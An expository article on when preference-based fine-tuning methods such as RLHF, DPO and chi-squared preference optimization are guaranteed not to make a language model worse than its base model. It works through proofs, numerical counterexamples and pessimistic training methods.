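# When preference-based fine-tuning is guaranteed not to make a language model worse than its base model

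## What "no worse than the base model" means, and when it holds exactly

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People or other AI systems judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and developers adjust the model to give the better kind of response more often. Before this stage, the model has usually learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers that people wrote. Here, "base model" means the model just before preference-based fine-tuning, though much of the literature uses the term for the model before it learns from demonstrations.

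Developers use preferences because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. But preference-based fine-tuning does not guarantee improvement, because the judgements are noisy and cover only a small sample of the model's possible responses, and training extrapolates from them. A developer may therefore want to know when the tuned model is certain to be at least as good as the base model. The proof takes a few lines in one idealised case, and most of the difficulty is in working out how far real training departs from that case.

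### From preference pairs to a tuned model

Preference-based fine-tuning uses a set of preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, but no score for either response.

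To get from such records to something a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has an unobserved score r(x, y), the true reward, and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. This doesn't affect comparisons between two models on the same prompts, because the shift moves both average rewards equally.

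The assumption is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that annotators differ in ways no single score can represent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a learned reward r̂ by choosing the function that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

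−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

They then train the model π to score highly on r̂ while staying near a reference policy π_ref, usually the base model. The objective is

average of r̂(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength β determines how large the penalty is for a given divergence. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty is usually included because without it the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

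This objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best model is

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the two extremes. As β grows, the solution returns to the reference policy, and as β approaches zero it concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. The multiplication also means that a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) puts this as a general property: tuning under a KL penalty reweights responses the base model already supports and adds none that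 it rules out.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains depends only on the model in training and the reference policy, and DPO minimises the average over preference pairs of

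−log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair wrongly. The KL penalty enters through the assumption that the trained model has the form of the exact solution, rather than appearing in the formula. As Raheja and Pochhi note, the constraint therefore holds only at the optimum, not during training.

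### What "no worse" can mean

Most theorems concern average true reward, J(π), which is the average of r(x, y) when prompts x come from a fixed distribution and responses y come from π. In this sense, the tuned model is no worse than the base model if J(tuned) ≥ J(base).

Evaluators more often report a win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the tuned model's response to the base model's, where 50% means the two models are tied. Win rate and average reward can disagree. Suppose the base model always gives a response with reward 0, while the tuned model gives one with reward 1 four times in five and one with reward −5 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the tuned model wins about 59% of comparisons, yet its average reward is −0.2, because a terrible response counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate, however low its reward. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that,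 under the Bradley-Terry assumption, average reward corresponds exactly to averaging the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. The same paper argues that win rate, up to a transformation of this kind, is the only evaluation that rests on preference data alone. This matters when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because there is then no true reward to average.

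A stricter reading requires the tuned model to do at least as well as the base model on every prompt. Because J is an average, a tuned model that writes better emails but gives worse medical advice can still score higher on J than the base model.

The model may also get worse at abilities that the preferences never measured. Comparing summaries of forum posts, for example, doesn't test whether the model can still do arithmetic. A user who finds the new model worse at arithmetic can fairly complain, even if its summaries improved by every measure the developers took.

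Returning the base model unchanged satisfies all of these readings, and so does setting β so large that training barely changes the model. A guarantee that the model gets no worse is therefore useful only if the training procedure can also improve it.

### The exact case

Suppose that the true reward r is known, that the reference policy is the base model, and that training finds the model π_β with the highest value of

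F(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the KL divergence averages over the same prompts as J. The base model is itself one of the candidates. Its divergence from itself is zero, so it pays no penalty and F(π_base) = J(π_base). The winning candidate scores at least as much:

J(π_β) − β · KL(π_β ‖ π_base) ≥ J(π_base).

Moving the penalty to the other side gives the guarantee:

J(π_β) ≥ J(π_base) + β · KL(π_β ‖ π_base).

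The tuned model's average true reward must be at least the base model's plus the KL penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, so the tuned model cannot have a lower average true reward than the base model.

The same inequality holds for any model that training produces, as long as its F is at least J(π_base). The trained model does not have to be the best of all possible models, and the argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model or the size of the network.

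The bound leaves some of the gain out, and the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues contains the algebra that recovers it. They rewrite the objective in terms of distance from the optimum, which in the present notation gives

F(π) = β · (average of log Z(x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

At π = π_β the final term vanishes. At π = π_base the left side is J(π_base). Subtracting one equation from the other yields

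J(π_β) − J(π_base) = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π_β)].

The gain equals β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, May 2026) presents this as a theorem. The proof averages the logarithm of π_β/π_base under each model and subtracts one average from the other. Earlier work had given only an upper bound on the gain, which was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and required an assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. The identity does not require that assumption.

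The guarantee also holds for each prompt separately, so in this idealised case π_β meets the stricter reading of "no worse" too. If the base model's possible responses to a prompt do not all have the same reward, π_β differs from the base model on that prompt and the gain is strictly positive.

A companion theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues covers the remaining readings. Take any score s of a response, whether or not training used it. For a single prompt, tuning on r changes the average of s by

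Cov(s, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the base model. To read off the win rate, let s be a response's chance of beating a fresh response from the base model. Under the Bradley-Terry model this chance rises with r, and so does e^(r/β). Two quantities that both rise with r cannot have a negative covariance, so the win rate is at least 50%.

The same argument does not apply to an ability that the reward leaves out. If s measures that ability, the average of s falls whenever s and e^(r/β) have a negative covariance among the base model's responses. Even perfect training on a perfectly known reward can therefore make a model worse at an ability that the true reward leaves out.

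### Three responses, with numbers

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, of which A is neutral, B is good and C is bad. The base model gives A and B about equally often, and C 1% of the time.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Tuned probability (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.272 |
| B | 0.49 | 1 | 0.726 |
| C | 0.01 | −1 | 0.002 |

The base model's value is 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the three base probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 0.368, which gives 0.500, 1.332 and 0.004. These sum to Z = 1.836, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. The tuned model's value is about 0.72, a gain of 0.244.

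The divergence of the tuned model from the base, KL(π_β ‖ π_base), is 0.116, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.127. Their sum is the gain, apart from rounding in the last digit. The simple inequality guarantees a gain of only 0.116, a little less than half the actual gain. The tuned model now gives the good response nearly three times in four, but its win rate against the base is only about 56%, because both models often give the same response and the judge still prefers the worse response 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1.

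The tuned value rises as β falls. At β = 10 it is 0.51, barely above the base model's value. At β = 0.5 it is 0.88, and as β approaches zero it approaches 1, the reward of B. It cannot exceed 1, because the base model produces nothing with a higher reward than B.

Suppose only response A cites a source, and citations don't affect the true reward. Tuning at β = 1 cuts the share of responses that cite a source from 50% to 27%. A reader who cares about citations is worse off, even though every premise of the proof holds.

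Response C barely affects any of these figures, but it matters because it is rare. A few dozen comparisons drawn from the base model might include C once or not at all, so its estimated reward could be far off. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its estimated reward, including any error in that estimate.

### Premises that practice breaks

Nobody has the true reward. Developers put the learned reward r̂ in its place, and the proof then goes through for r̂ alone: the tuned model's average learned reward is no lower than the base model's. For the true reward, the covariance formula gives the exact condition. On a given prompt, the fully optimised model is no worse than the base precisely when

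Cov(r, e^(r̂/β)) ≥ 0

among the base model's responses. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A learned reward can be wrong about many responses and still pass, provided that the exponential puts its extra weight mostly on good ones. But the exponential also magnifies mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the model tuned on r̂ with the one that the true reward would have produced, and their expression for the shortfall contains the factor e^((r̂ − r)/β), so a smaller β makes a given error count for more. They also prove that averaging n learned rewards closes this gap at a rate of 1/√n, on the assumption that the individual errors cancel out on average. Errors that all the reward models share do not cancel, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work. Much of the finite-data theory deals with the same weakness by other routes, through how well the data cover the responses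 in question and through training on deliberately low estimates of uncertain rewards.

Real training also stops short of the maximum. The rewritten objective shows how much this matters. For any model π, with the true reward,

J(π) − J(π_base) = β · [KL(π ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π_β) − KL(π ‖ π_β)].

The model falls below its base only if its distance from the optimum exceeds the sum of the other two terms. A run that starts at the base model and makes steady progress on F never meets this condition, so incomplete optimisation of the right objective mainly limits how much the model improves, rather than making it worse than its base.

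Experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how incomplete optimisation is in practice. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and searching widely for good settings. At every KL divergence they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. A learned reward model scored the responses in both training and evaluation, so the experiments measure how well the algorithms optimise that score, not whether people would have liked the results.

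The closed-form solution assumes a model that can take any set of probabilities, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. The average guarantee for the penalised objective still holds, because the network can represent the base model, so the best model it can represent scores at least J(π_base). However, improving the score on some prompts may now lower it on others.

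DPO loses more of this guarantee, because its loss matches the penalised objective only if the network can represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network cannot, DPO selects the model whose implied reward is closest to the true one, with closeness weighted by how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. The paper proves that this can reverse the order of preferences and lower the average true reward, even with unlimited data from an exact Bradley-Terry model and a base model that gives every response equal probability.

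The proof also assumes that the penalty measures distance from the base model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the model that wrote the responses is available. Otherwise, they fit a substitute reference policy to the preferred responses in the dataset. The base model then has its own penalty, β · KL(π_base ‖ π_ref), and the guarantee weakens by that amount, so a tuned model could be better than the substitute but worse than the base model.

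Finally, J is an average over the training prompts, so the guarantee holds only for those prompts. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so tuning it on some prompts also affects its responses to prompts outside the training set. This would not happen if the model stored a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose tuning raises the average reward by 0.3 on everyday questions and lowers it by 1 on legal questions. If 90% of the training prompts are everyday questions and the rest are legal, the average reward rises by 0.17. For a law firm that sends the model equal numbers of each, it falls by 0.35.

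## Counterexamples in which the KL penalty does not protect the base model's performance

The exact guarantee holds only when training uses the true reward. With a learned reward, a bad estimate of one response's reward can make the tuned model worse than its base model, even when training finds the exact optimum and the KL penalty measures distance from the base model.

### One wrong reward

In the three-response example, response C has a true reward of −1, and the base model produces it 1% of the time. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward for A (0) and B (1) but is 5 for C.

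One noisy judgement can cause an error this large. Fifty pairs drawn from the base model contain C about once, and under the Bradley-Terry model C wins such a comparison about one time in five. If C wins its only comparison, raising its estimated reward always makes the recorded preferences more probable, so the fitted reward rises to the maximum the developers allow, which is 5 here.

At β = 1, the exact solution multiplies C's base probability by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. The results for several values of β follow.

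| Model | Probability of C | True value | KL divergence from base | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| β = 4 | 0.030 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| β = 2 | 0.085 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| β = 1 | 0.448 | −0.05 | 1.44 | 20 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.982 | −0.97 | 4.4 | 96 |

At β = 1 the tuned model is clearly worse than its base, even though training increased the penalised objective as intended, from 0.54 to 1.20 when computed with the learned reward.

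The coverage coefficient in the last column measures how well the data cover the tuned model's responses. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the data policy, averaged over the tuned model's responses. The data policy is the model that wrote the compared responses, which here is the base model. A value of 1 means perfect coverage, and a large value means that the tuned model often gives responses that are rare in the data.

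The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it understates how far the model has moved into unseen responses. At β = 1 the tuned model gives C 45 times as often as the base model did. The coverage coefficient uses this full ratio, but the KL divergence uses only its logarithm, 3.8. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the difference can be exponential. For example, a tuned model can give some response 10% of the time, about 22,000 times as often as the base model did, while its KL divergence from the base stays below 1.

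### When no β is both safe and useful

A developer could avoid the loss in this example by choosing a larger β. The tuned model matches its base at a β just above 2 and outperforms it at larger values. But its highest score at any β is about 0.51, while always answering B would score 1. A β large enough to prevent the loss also prevents nearly all of the possible improvement.

The formula for the exact solution shows why. Before rescaling, a rare response with base probability p has weight p · e^(r̂/β). That weight is small only if β is well above r̂/log(1/p), which is about 1.1 for C. The good response B scores only 1 higher than A, so its share grows substantially only if β is around 1 or lower. No β works well when the first threshold is above the second.

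Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, report the same dilemma for DPO. They describe a bandit, a problem in which the learner picks from a fixed set of responses, where every β leaves DPO either unacceptably conservative or prone to overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. They attribute this to how far a KL penalty lets probabilities move. If rewards span a range R, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by a factor of order e^(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the probability ratio itself, lowers the limit to order 1 + R/β. With R = 6 and β = 1, these expressions are about 400 and 7.

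Huang and colleagues measure how far DPO falls short of a comparison model that the data cover well, so their result shows that DPO can miss an improvement that another method could obtain from the same data. This does not imply that DPO falls below its base model at every β, because a large enough β returns nearly the base model.

### Trusting the most likely reward

Without a penalty, the natural procedure is to fit the reward by maximum likelihood and always give the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this greedy rule in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, for the case where the true reward is a linear function of d known features of each response.

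The estimate converges as the number of comparisons n grows, with an error proportional to √(d/n), apart from a term for the confidence level. However, the measure of error weights each direction in feature space by how much the compared responses differ along it. An estimate can therefore have a small error by this measure and still be far off in a direction along which the compared responses barely differ. The greedy rule searches over all responses, including those whose scores depend on such directions.

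Zhu and colleagues prove that for every sample size above one, there are problems in which the greedy rule's expected true reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version of the rule, which uses low reward estimates for poorly covered responses, approaches the best possible expected reward as the amount of data grows.

In a variant of the three-response example, a gap persists at any sample size. Let A and B each have probability close to one half, and let C have probability 1/(2n), so that n pairs contain C once on average. The chance that C appears exactly once and wins is about 7%. When this happens, the greedy rule always answers C and earns −1, whereas B would have earned 1. These datasets alone add about 0.14 to the expected shortfall.

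The theorem compares the greedy rule with the optimum, not with the base model. In the variant, the base model's value is about 0.5. If the greedy rule picks B in the other 93% of cases, its average value over all possible datasets is about 0.86, well above the base model's. But a developer has only one dataset, and so has about a one-in-fourteen chance of ending up with a model that always gives the worst answer and performs far worse than the base model.

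The result also does not carry over directly to training with a KL penalty. With n = 5,000, C's base probability in the variant is 0.0001. Even if C's estimated reward is 5, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 produces C less than 1% of the time. The penalty protects the model when the bad response is rare enough relative to the size of the error in its estimated reward.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation already used in policy training can supply the necessary pessimism, but Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is generally too weak to do so. Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-penalised RLHF has no meaningful guarantee if the data cover only the comparison model. The wrong-reward example supports the doubts raised by Huang, Song and their colleagues, at least for moderate amounts of data.

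### Where DPO's penalty does not reach

RLHF estimates its KL penalty on responses sampled from the model being trained. DPO never samples from that model and computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so it cannot directly penalise a shift in probability to responses outside it.

Song and colleagues turn this difference into a counterexample with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy gives only y₁ and y₂, so y₃ never appears in the data. The construction goes as follows:

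1. Take the exact KL-penalised optimum, which divides all its probability between y₁ and y₂.
2. Lower the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂, the rewards that DPO reads off the model's probabilities, by the same small amount e. This multiplies both probabilities by e^(−e/β), where the outer e is the base of natural logarithms.
3. Give the missing probability, 1 − e^(−e/β), to y₃.

The new model's implicit reward is still nearly correct on every response the reference policy gives. But the model now gives a response that the reference policy never gives, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and its penalised objective is minus infinity.

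The DPO loss does not penalize the change, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and lowering both by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. The new model therefore has the same loss as the optimum.

Whether the new model has a lower average true reward than its base depends on the true reward of y₃. Suppose β = 1, y₁ and y₂ have true rewards 1 and 0, and the base model gives each half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. The exact optimum scores 0.73. An error of 0.1 moves 9.5% of the probability to y₃. The new model then scores 0.66 if y₃ has reward 0, which still beats the base, but only 0.19 if y₃ has reward −5. It does worse than the base when the reward of y₃ is below about −1.7.

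The penalty is infinite partly because the reference probability of y₃ is exactly zero. Language models normally give every possible response a nonzero probability. If the reference probability of y₃ were one in a billion, and y₃ still never appeared in the data, the same shift would produce a KL divergence of only about 1.8, but the true reward would fall just as much.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one. For IPO, Song and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the returned model minimises the loss exactly, with unlimited data. Some minimisers still have a penalised objective of minus infinity, again because comparisons of the same two responses, however many there are, give no information about a third.

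RLHF avoids this particular failure because any probability on y₃ would incur an infinite penalty. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, no model can gain more than 2R in learned reward, so the argument behind the exact guarantee shows that the fully optimised model satisfies KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail too if the learned reward of y₃ could grow without limit, but they consider that unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

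A fine-tuned model can stay within the reference policy's support and still perform worse than the reference policy. In the wrong-reward example, the model's KL divergence is 1.44, well below the limit of 10, yet it performs worse than its base. Song and colleagues prove a performance bound for RLHF that multiplies the typical reward error on the reference policy's responses by the largest probability ratio the KL limit allows. In the example, the typical error is 0.6 and the ratio is at least 45, so the bound is at least 27, up to a constant, which is too large to be useful when the true rewards span only 2.

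### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The failures so far depend on responses that the data cover poorly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO can make a model worse than its base even without such gaps in the data, if the network can represent only a limited set of policies. The proof uses a family of models with a single adjustable parameter θ.

The model chooses among three responses, "best", "middling" and "worst", whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. It gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1 respectively. The base model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time and its expected true reward is 1. Raising θ makes the middling response more common and the best response less common, and no value of θ makes both more common than the worst.

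Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and worst responses. Judges prefer the middling one, and DPO can fit that preference only by raising θ. Training settles at θ = 1/β, where the implicit rewards of these two responses differ by the correct amount. The tuned model gives the best response less often than the base model does, and at β = 1 its value is 0.85, below the base model's. This model already minimises the DPO loss, so a better optimiser would not help.

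The mix of comparisons decides the outcome:

| Training in the same family, β = 1 | θ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only middling–worst pairs | 1 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three kinds of pair equally common | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| KL-penalised optimum with the true reward | −1.0 | 1.42 |

If the two kinds of pair that include the best response are equally common, DPO performs worse than the base model only when pairs of the middling and worst responses make up more than about 65% of the data. The best response can therefore appear in a third of all comparisons and still become less likely. But pairs of distinct responses drawn independently from this base model would contain all three kinds equally often, and DPO would then improve on the base model, so the counterexample needs a dataset with a different mix of pairs from the one the base model would generate.

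This example shows that coverage alone is not enough. Song and colleagues show that DPO's performance is guaranteed if the implicit reward is accurate and coverage holds, meaning that no trainable model can give any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. Here that multiple is at most 3, but the implicit reward is inaccurate because no value of θ reproduces the true reward.

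*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a milder failure from a similar family of models. Two good responses share the same reward and a third has reward zero, but the model can raise one good response relative to the third only by lowering the other. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the opposing effects cancel, so DPO returns exactly the reference policy, whatever the size of the reward or of β. In one version, the good responses are worth 12, β is 1 and the paper limits how far the parameter can move. The base model and DPO both score 8, while the best model in the family scores about 10.6 by heavily favouring one good response. DPO is therefore no worse than its base here, but it achieves none of the available improvement. It still returns the reference policy when new comparisons are collected during training with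 a sampler designed for DPO.

RLHF has the same weakness if its reward model is too simple. Shi and colleagues reverse the example by restricting the reward model and leaving the tuned model unrestricted. The fitted reward is then constant, so RLHF returns the reference policy while DPO finds the optimum. They also prove that RLHF and DPO give the same result when the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that DPO can represent implicitly. In the one-parameter family above, therefore, RLHF with an equally limited reward model and the same unbalanced data also scores 0.85, below its base.

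Shi and colleagues checked the direction of these effects by tuning a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on safety preferences, using another model's score as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the tuned model's layers, and worse when they restricted the reward model. These runs compare the two methods with each other and do not show that either made the model worse than it was before tuning.

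### From possible failures to ordinary training

One counterexample refutes a claim that a method never makes a model worse. It also shows an assumption that any valid guarantee must add, such as better coverage, a more accurate reward or a richer class of models. It does not show how often training fails, because the rewards and data were chosen to produce the failure.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output a model like the one in the y₃ construction. Many models have equally low loss, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises.

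Simulations by Song and colleagues suggest that the effect of fine-tuning on responses outside the comparison data depends heavily on generalisation. In one, they described 100 responses by 16 features and compared only the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and a reinforcement-learning method raised its probability because its reward could be inferred from the features. In another, they gave 500 responses unrelated rewards and drew 10,000 comparisons from half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the comparisons contained no information about their quality. Real language models lie between these settings, since similar answers often have similar quality but a network can also extrapolate wrongly.

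Some evidence suggests that language models do drift in this way. When Song and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, DPO reached KL divergences of 45 and 69 from the reference policy. Adding an explicit KL penalty on the model's own samples reduced these to 27 and 49. It also raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42% to 46% for the smaller model and from 44% to 51% for the larger one. This fits the argument that DPO constrains its model only weakly outside the data, although the experiment does not show whether DPO's summaries were worse than the base model's.

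Comparisons with the starting model give mixed results. Song and colleagues also applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75, but its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 26.0% to 28.4%. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on general chat preferences raised its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 25.4% to 27.1%, but lowered it on the law questions from 27.3% to 23.6% and on the history questions from 38.1% to 32.6%. These losses could come from poor coverage, a limited model class, or preferences that never measured legal or historical knowledge.

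## Theorems for pessimistic training on the base model's own responses

In the wrong-reward example, training relied on an overestimate of the reward for a response that the data barely covered. An underestimate would have done far less harm, because the tuned model would only have avoided a response that the base model rarely gives. Pessimistic training therefore scores each response by a low estimate of its reward, and lowers the estimate most where the data leave the reward most uncertain. In the simplest theorems, the base model generated the compared responses and also serves as the reference policy.

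### Why low estimates protect the base model

The general argument has three steps:

1. Build an estimate r_low from the preference data that, with high probability, is no higher than the true reward r for any response.
2. Train the model π̂ with the highest average of r_low, written J_low(π̂).
3. Compare π̂ with any other model π that training could have chosen:

J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π) = J(π) − (average of r − r_low under π).

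The first inequality holds because r_low never exceeds r, and the second because π̂ maximises J_low. The tuned model therefore falls short of π by at most the average gap between r and r_low on π's responses. The bound does not depend on errors on other responses, even those that π̂ gives often.

Ordinary training lacks this protection. If the learned reward can be too high as well as too low, the same chain of inequalities includes the average error under both π̂ and π. The error under π̂ is more dangerous because optimisation favours overestimated responses, and nobody knows before training which responses those will be. The bound must therefore be an all-policy guarantee, which allows for the worst-covered model that training could produce. Pessimism gives a single-policy guarantee, which needs good coverage only of the comparison model.

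If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's responses is ε, the average error under another model is at most ε times the square root of that model's coverage coefficient. In the three-response example, always answering B has a coefficient of about 2, and always answering C has one of 100. An all-policy guarantee has to allow for an error of 10ε, because training might produce a model that always answers C. A single-policy guarantee that compares the trained model with always answering B has to allow for only about 1.4ε.

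When the comparison is the base model, the coefficient is 1, its smallest possible value, so the tuned model scores at least J(π_base) − ε. Huang and colleagues point out that any single-policy guarantee implies that the tuned model is never much worse than the model that generated the data. The margin ε typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but it is not zero with finite data. There is also a small chance that r_low is too high somewhere, in which case the argument fails.

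A stricter method can remove the margin in principle. Preferences reveal only differences in reward, so a developer can measure every reward relative to the base model's average. The developer then collects all the reward functions that fit the data acceptably well, scores each model by its lowest average reward over that set, and picks the model with the highest score. The base model averages zero under every reward function in the set, so the chosen model scores at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen model is at least as good as the base model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, describe such a worst-case search over a confidence set as the standard form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues note, however, that nobody can run the search efficiently for a large language model. With little data, the search may also return the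 base model.

Pessimistic training comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions. In that field, "safe policy improvement" means returning a policy that is no worse than the one that produced the log. Early theorems on pessimism covered problems with a small number of situations, or with rewards linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues applied pessimism to preference data. Their rule is guaranteed to return a model nearly as good as any model the data cover well, but only if rewards are linear in known features. Extending pessimism to neural networks is harder because no one has a reliable way to compute how uncertain a network's reward estimates are.

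### The wrong reward under pessimism

In the wrong-reward example, the learned rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 5, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 from the learned rewards of A and B, which the data cover well, and 6 from that of C, which appeared in only one comparison. The low estimates are then −0.1, 0.9 and −1, none of which exceeds the true reward. Training on these estimates with a KL penalty at β = 1 gives a true value of 0.72. The base model's true value is 0.48, and training without the subtractions gives −0.05.

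The three-step argument guarantees much less, only 0.38, because the average gap between the true and low rewards on the base model's responses is about 0.10.

These subtractions are chosen by hand, and with only fifty comparisons the gap between A and B would be uncertain by about 0.45. This uncertainty hardly affects the result, since subtracting 0.5 from both A and B also gives 0.72. The estimate for C also does not have to be low enough to satisfy the premise. If the developer subtracts only 3, C's estimated reward is 2, which is still too high, but the tuned model scores 0.65.

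A chi-squared penalty achieves a similar effect without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. It charges β times the coverage coefficient, so that training maximises

average of r̂ under π − β · (average of π/π_base under π).

| Training on the wrong learned reward | Probability of C | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.448 | −0.05 |
| KL penalty, best β (about 3.5) | 0.035 | 0.51 |
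| KL penalty on the lowered rewards, β = 1 | 0.002 | 0.72 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | 0.032 | 0.57 |
| Chi-squared penalty, best β (about 0.27) | 0.093 | 0.81 |

The same β means different things under the two penalties, so it is fairest to compare them at their best settings. The chi-squared penalty reaches 0.81, and the KL penalty reaches at most 0.51. A developer could not find either optimum without knowing the true reward. But with the chi-squared penalty, the model is better than its base at every β above about 0.08, and some of those settings achieve most of the possible improvement, whereas none in the KL penalty's safe range do.

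A short proof explains the difference. Let s be the standard deviation of the error r̂ − r over the base model's responses, and let 1 + u² be the tuned model's coverage coefficient.

1. As in the exact case, the tuned model's average learned reward must exceed the base model's by at least the extra penalty it pays, βu².
2. The error in this apparent gain is at most u·s, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
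3. The true gain is therefore at least βu² − us, which is never below −s²/(4β).

As the model moves away from its base, the penalty grows with u² while the possible error grows only with u, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error. In the example, s² is 0.356, and at β = 1 the tuned model can be at most 0.09 worse than its base. A KL penalty can end up smaller than the possible error. At β = 1, the KL penalty on the tuned model is 1.44, while the possible error, u·s, is about 2.6.

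### Chi-squared preference optimization

The chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) of Huang and colleagues brings this penalty into DPO, so that it needs no separate reward model. Where the DPO loss contains β log z, with z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the χPO loss contains β(z + log z). The loss for one preference pair is

−log σ(clip[β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l)]),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where the true rewards lie between 0 and R.

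The extra z adds the chi-squared penalty, which limits probability ratios more tightly. At β = 1, if a response starts at its reference probability, raising its implicit reward by 5 requires its probability to increase 148-fold under DPO, but only about 4.5-fold under χPO.

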